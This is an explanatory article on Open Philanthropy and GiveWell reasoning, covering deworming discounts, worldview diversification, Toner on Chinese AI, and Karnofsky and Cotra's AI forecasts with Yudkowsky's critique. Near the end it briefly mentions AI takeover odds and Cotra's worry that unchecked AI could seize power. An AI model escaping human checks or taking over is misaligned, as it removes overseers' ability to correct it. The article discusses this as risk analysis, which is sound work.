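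Worm infections were also unusually common in Busia. About 81% of the children had hookworm, compared with 24% in the areas served by Deworm the World, a programme GiveWell recommended. Roodman found that as infections become rarer, heavy infections decline faster than infections in general, so he preferred to compare the number of worm eggs in stool samples. By that measure, infections in Deworm the World's areas were about 16% as intense as in Busia. GiveWell's staff typically multiplied the Kenyan benefit by 14%, which he thought was about right. For another charity, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, he thought the benefit might need to be halved again.

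### Acting on flawed evidence

The 2017 episode was mainly about how to act when all the evidence is flawed. In his posts, Roodman used the statistician John Tukey's distinction between reaching a conclusion and making a decision. A scientist can say that the evidence is too weak and wait for more, but a donor who waits has still made a decision, because the money is either given to something else or not given at all.

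GiveWell divided the Kenyan benefit by roughly ten because children elsewhere have fewer worms, and by another ten out of general caution, for a total discount of about 99%. An invented example shows how a treatment can still be worth funding after that discount. Evidence Action's *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* puts the cost of treating a child at under $0.50. The example uses $0.50 and assumes that, if the Kenyan result applied in full, one treatment would add $200 to a child's future earnings in today's money. The well-proven alternative is giving cash, which delivers about $0.90 to a poor person for every dollar donated.

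| Discount for doubt | Benefit per treatment | Benefit per dollar | Better than cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $400 | Yes |
| 90% | $20 | $40 | Yes |
| 99% | $2 | $4 | Yes |
| 99.9% | $0.20 | $0.40 | No |

At a 99% discount, deworming does more than four times as much good as cash. The two are equal at a discount of about 99.8%. This comparison uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Roodman pointed out that the 99% does not have to mean that deworming has a 1% chance of working. It may also mean that the pills work nearly everywhere but do much less good than in Busia.

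These discounts are guesses. The cut for lighter infections is at least based on egg counts, but nobody measured the cut for caution. In the example, cash loses at a 99% discount and wins at 99.9%, and no one can tell those two levels of doubt apart by intuition. A fixed discount also rewards exaggeration, since a charity could overcome it by claiming a large enough effect. This is a greater problem for more speculative giving, such as grants to reduce risks from AI, where there are no trials to check the claims against.

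GiveWell has argued that a donor should weigh any estimate against what experience suggests about charities in general, and should trust the estimate less when it has more room for error. Suppose most programmes deliver about $0.50 of benefit per dollar, give or take $5, and the $400 estimate has a margin of error of $100. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the weight on the estimate is 5² ÷ (5² + 100²), or about 0.25%. The donor's best guess is $0.50 plus 0.25% of the remaining $399.50, or about $1.50, so deworming still looks better than cash. But if the margin of error is $200, the best guess falls to $0.75, and cash looks better.

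This method explains why a surprising claim deserves a larger discount. The donor still has to guess the margin of error, but every other choice involves a guess too. Ignoring the Kenyan study means discounting it by 100%, and accepting it in full means discounting it by zero. GiveWell at least published its numbers, so critics could say which one they thought was wrong. When White objected to relying on one study, Roodman asked him why waiting would be better in expectation than going ahead.

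Roodman found the position unsatisfying. He thought GiveWell's estimate was reasonable, but that deworming programmes might easily do much more or much less good than it implied. Since donors and governments were prepared to spend so much on the pills, he wanted them to set aside a small share for research, such as tracing the children from old short-term trials to see how they turned out.

### Deworming since 2017

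Some of the supporting evidence has weakened since then. GiveWell had also relied on a study of a campaign against hookworm in the American South a century ago. The campaign seemed to have raised children's later earnings, but Roodman reexamined the study and found no break in the long-term trends that would point to the campaign as the cause. GiveWell's *Deworm the World* summarizes his post on this. GiveWell took his findings into account and kept recommending deworming charities.

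Researchers have now followed the Kenyan pupils for about 20 years, and the measured benefit appears to shrink over time. Because the estimates are so noisy, GiveWell sees only even odds that the decline is real, and it reduced its estimate of the benefits by about 10%. The evidence on short-term health is more favorable, with a 2024 meta-analysis finding significant gains in children's weight and growth where worms are common, according to Everydrop.

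Outside reviewers have reached different conclusions. In *Economic losers*, a review for the research group SoGive, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues estimated that deworming is 6 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 times. Their estimate was lower mainly because some dewormed children may later earn more at the expense of other workers, for example by getting jobs that someone else would have had. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming charities Comprehensive Summary* reports only a small and uncertain effect on happiness and does not recommend giving to deworming programmes for now.

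GiveWell dropped four deworming programmes from its list of top charities in 2022, after changing its criteria for the list. Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, asked whether the Worm Wars were back. Natalie Crispin, a GiveWell senior programme officer, said in a statement published by Evidence Action that the decision did not reflect any change of opinion about cost-effectiveness.

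GiveWell has kept funding deworming on a modest scale. In March 2024 it recommended a $4.4 million grant to Deworm the World, funded by Open Philanthropy, and in April 2025 it added $1.4 million for work in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in 2027. The second grant was about a third of 1% of what GiveWell gave out that year, when its largest areas were malaria, vaccination, malnutrition and safe water. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) concluded, without much confidence, that its past deworming grants in India had probably been about as cost-effective as GiveWell now requires.

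GiveWell's present position on deworming varies by place. In *Evidence Action's Deworm the World*, which explains the 2024 grant, GiveWell judged mass deworming likely to be cost-effective where little has been done before, as in parts of Nigeria and Pakistan. In Kenya and India, the programme seems to have reduced the number of worms, and Deworm the World is cutting costs and considering when to leave. GiveWell remains very unsure how many years of treatment are worth paying for.

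## AI: Helen Toner's interview, and the case Karnofsky and Cotra made elsewhere

Only one of the four interviews is about AI, and it has more to do with China than with Open Philanthropy's grants. In April 2019 Toner told Galef that Americans tend to overrate China's strength in AI because they rely on poor measures of it. In essays and on other podcasts, Karnofsky and Cotra made Open Philanthropy's case for spending heavily on AI risk. They argued that a very rich donor should divide its money among several views of what matters most. Karnofsky also came to think that AI might transform the world soon enough to deserve top priority among causes.

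### Toner on China

Toner had recently come back from China, where the search company Baidu impressed her less than she had expected. Baidu runs the country's main search engine, but Toner said that hardly anyone used its maps and that it had no equivalent of Gmail or Google Docs. Its Western nickname, "the Google of China", suggests a wider range of popular products than she described. She had also heard many stories of bad management at the company.

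In Washington, Toner kept hearing that China must have a built-in advantage in machine learning, which needs a lot of data, because it has more people and weaker privacy rules. Galef had heard the same idea expressed by comparing data to oil. Toner thought each step of the argument was partly true, but that it treated consumer data as if it were all data. A record of someone's purchases doesn't help a car steer. The US has far more military data, such as satellite imagery, and the internet is largely in English. From what she had read, American data for self-driving cars was also better.

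Galef then raised the often-cited statistic that China publishes more papers than the US on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Toner thought the number meant something but disliked how people quoted it without caveats. Some counts seemed to assign papers to China based on whether an author's surname was Chinese. Galef pointed out that many people with Chinese surnames work at American AI companies, and Toner added that many of them are American citizens. Even someone counting carefully has to decide which country to credit when a Chinese citizen at an American university publishes a paper. Incentives to publish also differ. Toner's partner, a chemistry student spending a month in Shanghai, had learned that his professor's salary there depended on how many papers the lab produced.

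The complaint about surnames does not apply to every count. The AI Index, an annual report on the field, was already sorting papers by their authors' employers in 2018. But that method doesn't account for the quality of the papers or the pressure to publish them.

The notes on Rationally Speaking's website list the "AI arms race" as another flawed notion that Galef and Toner discussed. Toner's points about measurement are one reason to distrust it, because a race needs some way of telling who is ahead. Her point about data suggests that there is also no single race, since if each application needs its own kind of data, a country can lead in one and trail in another.

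They also discussed whether countries could cooperate on AI. Toner had had about five substantial conversations with Chinese scientists, and they were not encouraging. Western researchers usually had a considered view of how AI would affect society, even if they worried about jobs and dismissed everything else. The Chinese professors told her that AI would be a good tool and that they hadn't really thought about risks. Toner wondered whether people in China learn early that strong opinions about society are dangerous, but acknowledged that the professors might just have been wary of a foreigner asking strange questions.

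Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk, which Elon Musk had helped to spread, might not have reached China. Toner was not convinced, because Western researchers already had opinions on the subject before that debate became widespread. Five conversations cannot settle this, but the answer matters for cooperation, because it is easier to explain an unfamiliar argument to scientists than to get them to discuss a subject that feels unsafe. Toner's doubts about China's strength are a modest reason for hope, since a government that expects to be overtaken is less likely to accept limits on its own work.

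As of late 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American ones. American policy has focused more on computing power than on data, through controls on advanced chip exports to China that began in October 2022.

Galef asked whether Toner's think tank cared more about AI already in use or about a future superintelligence. Toner said it worked on whatever policymakers would find useful, which mostly meant technology that existed or soon would. So even this interview hardly covered superintelligence, the possibility that had led Open Philanthropy to work on AI.

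### Dividing a fortune among worldviews

Open Philanthropy had to weigh speculative work on AI against bed nets and campaigns for better treatment of hens. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), an essay for its website, Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty that favours one kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven help for the poor, another help for farm animals, and a third the prevention of global catastrophes.

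A donor who simply maximizes expected value will give nearly everything to one of them. GiveWell estimated at the time that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at egg buyers spared more than 200 hens from cages for every dollar. If each hen has two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, and $100 buys 10,000.

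Anyone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should therefore give all $100 to the hen campaigns. So should anyone who values the human year 100 times as much, because the money would still do 100 times as much good for hens. Someone who thinks hens don't matter should give the campaigns nothing. The two causes are about equal only within a narrow range of values. Uncertainty does little to make them equal, because even a 1% chance that hens count as much as people makes the campaigns worth 100 human years.

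Investors diversify because losing all their money would ruin them. Karnofsky pointed out that a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing does not go bankrupt, so that reason for diversifying doesn't apply to philanthropy.

His first argument for splitting was that causes run out of good opportunities. For causes such as animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Here the $100 stands for a large fortune, and one unit is the good that $10 does in one of the nine ordinary worldviews.

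| Assumption | All $100 to the favourite | $10 to each of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite 5 times as good, returns never diminish | 50 | 14 |
| Favourite 5 times as good, ten times the money does twice the good | 10 | 14 |
| Favourite 100 times as good, ten times the money does twice the good | 200 | 109 |

With diminishing returns, splitting the money does more good than backing only the favourite, as long as the favourite is less than nine times as good as the others. The advantage grows if the donor may have badly misjudged the causes. Karnofsky supposed that one of the ten, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. A donor who splits the money is certain to fund the 1,000-unit cause and gets about 1,011 units on average. A donor who backs only the favourite gets about 208, almost all of it from the one-in-ten chance that the favourite is the 1,000-unit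 cause.

His second argument treats the worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before knowing which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the fortune must also fund the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall off. If Karnofsky's guess about returns is right, the rich person would achieve half as much for their own cause, and the others would gain a great deal. Cotra discussed such agreements, under the name "fairness agreements", with Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in January 2021.

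In that interview Cotra also discussed which worldviews deserved a share. She had a lot of sympathy for one devoted to economic growth, which was not on Open Philanthropy's list. Some listeners objected to her separating concern for animals from longtermism, the view that what happens to future generations matters enormously, since a person can hold both. One of them raised this with her afterwards and concluded that they basically agreed. The boundaries matter because dividing one worldview in two might give it two shares. Karnofsky never proposed equal shares, but he also had no formula for setting unequal ones.

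He also gave some practical reasons. Open Philanthropy might change its mind in ten years, and would then be glad to have staff who already knew the other causes. It could also learn more about its own judgement. Karnofsky thought its work on AI was more likely than not to have no impact, so a failure there would prove little, but ten failures in ten different causes would be a bad sign. He did not recommend splitting to ordinary donors, whether they give $100 a year or even $100,000.

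The main objection is that splitting gives up expected value whenever one worldview looks far better than the rest, as in the last row of the table. Some people argue that so much is at stake in the far future that it should get all the money, even if the arguments for focusing on it have a 99% chance of being wrong. Karnofsky agreed that a large enough advantage would outweigh diminishing returns, but he doubted that anyone could be so sure of the advantage, because intelligent people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected them. Overall, he thought the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark", though he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model.

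The organization now relies more on a different reply. The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* mainly argues that there may be no common scale for comparing a hen's suffering with a human life or with the survival of civilization. The organization accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and divides money according to how credible each worldview seems. It now has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals.

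The two replies do not fit together well. The table only makes sense if someone can add up the good done in different worldviews, because without a common scale nobody can say that 14 is better than 10. Giving up the scale answers the objection, but then no calculation can show whether AI should get a tenth of the money or half.

### Why Karnofsky put AI first

Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) discusses AI risk first. Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much a donor can achieve). It considered AI risk important because of the prospect of transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and wrote that without that belief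 he would not have made the cause such a high priority.

Few donors were paying for work on the risks, so it was neglected. As for tractability, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, help a research field grow and attract other funders. He took much of his technical advice from three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned readers that the three were fairly junior and did not represent the field. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

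In 2021 Karnofsky made a broader argument in a series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century". If AI could do the work of scientists and engineers, it could speed up the invention of everything else, including better AI. Centuries of change might then happen in a few years and lead to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for an extremely long time. Karnofsky thought this kind of AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. If so, people alive today may have unusual influence over everything that follows. Ezra Klein, who interviewed him for The New York Times, told listeners that he had "a lot of trouble believing" some of the predictions but thought they were worth considering.

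Cotra explained the mechanism to 80,000 Hours in 2025. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which led to more food and then to more people, so growth sped up. The economy grew by perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC and grows by about 2% in rich countries today. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, the loop could start again without waiting for children to grow up. Sceptics point out that growth has stayed at about 2% for the last 150 years, even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth therefore run from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000. Cotra is in the camp that expects fast growth, and she noted that each camp can explain why it thinks the other is wrong. The sceptics have seen many predicted revolutions fail to show up in the statistics, while those who expect fast growth have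 looked into particular bottlenecks and found none that would hold growth at 2%.

The dates came partly from a draft report that Cotra published in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody would be able to afford it, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. She based the computation estimates on biological comparisons. The lowest, about 10²⁸ operations, came from what a human brain does while a person grows up, and the highest, about 10⁴¹, from the whole of evolution. These differ by a factor of ten trillion, so much depended on which comparison she trusted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

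### Yudkowsky's criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has been warning about AI for more than two decades. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he accused Open Philanthropy of letting two bad estimates control its funding: that powerful AI was about 30 years away, and that the chance of it ruining humanity was under 10%. The first was Cotra's. For the second he pointed to a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky thought Carlsmith had made it look small by breaking the path to disaster into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. (Six steps with a 60% chance each come to less than 5%.)

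Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with more alarming views had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He did not think it was enough that staff had been free to disagree. He compared the organization to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while others are calling people to the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

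Some of the replies accepted Yudkowsky's summary of the beliefs. A researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were about right for the organization in 2020, although the figures left out a lot of detail. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Yudkowsky had also blamed effective altruists in Oxford, but the evidence there was against him. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had collected forecasts from eight colleagues, including himself. Their median dates for human-level AI ran from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034.

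The larger disagreement was about Open Philanthropy's grants. Several people argued that it had made them with early AI in mind, whatever its median forecast was, because a donor can do more about a danger few others are preparing for. One thought that most of its AI safety funding had gone to work suited to shorter timelines and higher risk, but gave no breakdown of the grants. Karnofsky replied under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what to do if only ten, five or three years were left. He also argued that making a good forecast differs from making a good decision. A trader can know whether to sell a stock without estimating the probability of every future price. In his view, many of those who expected AI soonest wanted less policy work and looser spending, and following them would often have made things worse.

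Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He suspected that researchers write what their funder wants to hear, and that a funder who thinks the danger is remote ends up paying for harmful papers. The researcher who had accepted his summary, however, remembered an Open Philanthropy employee once refusing to share an opinion so that grantees wouldn't adapt to it. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports as honest attempts to work things out in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were honest but did not think that excused the error.

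Whether Cotra's forecast was an error depends partly on what she was forecasting, which was AI that could raise the world economy's growth to 20–30% a year. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett still thinks a median of about 2050 is reasonable for that, though his own is around 2045. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, and he credited the exercise with changing his mind. Yudkowsky thinks a model that can yield either 2030 or 2050 only reflects the intuitions of whoever fills it in. That is a fair criticism of the report as a forecast, but his charge about the grants needs separate evidence, and neither side offered much.

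### Karnofsky and Cotra since then

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and now works at Anthropic. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50% and conceded that his earlier dates might be considered bad. He has become less pessimistic about the outcome. In 2022 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, and he would now lower the 90% to perhaps 50%. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder and owns significant equity in it. He objects when people infer his opinion on a particular issue from the marriage, but he doesn't deny that the conflict of interest may affect his views.

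Cotra now works on risk assessment at METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. In the 2025 interview she told Wiblin that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. She thought such systems might be running the factories that make their own chips within another year or two. Cotra sees a dilemma in AI companies' plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. Checking all of the AI's work would slow everything down, but people who stop checking may give it the power to take over. Researchers therefore need to find out when they can rely on the AI's work.

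She also described how Open Philanthropy had changed. Karnofsky had wanted answers to the ten best counterarguments and then to the replies, but after he left, the leadership wanted less of this research. The organization had once planned to publish its reasons for turning down grants but gave that up. As AI became a big industry, Open Philanthropy gained opponents who searched its publications for embarrassing material. In 2011 Karnofsky had answered doubters by saying that GiveWell showed its reasoning, so that answer is harder to give for Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

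Galef discussed the case for reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, with guests from outside Open Philanthropy. In episode 190 she and the philosopher Amanda Askell discussed Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The wager raises the same difficulty as giving everything to a cause that has a 1% chance of mattering enormously. She discussed 80,000 Hours' priorities with Wiblin in episode 226, and how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened with Ord in episode 262. Ord's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about one in six, with AI accounting for 10 percentage points.
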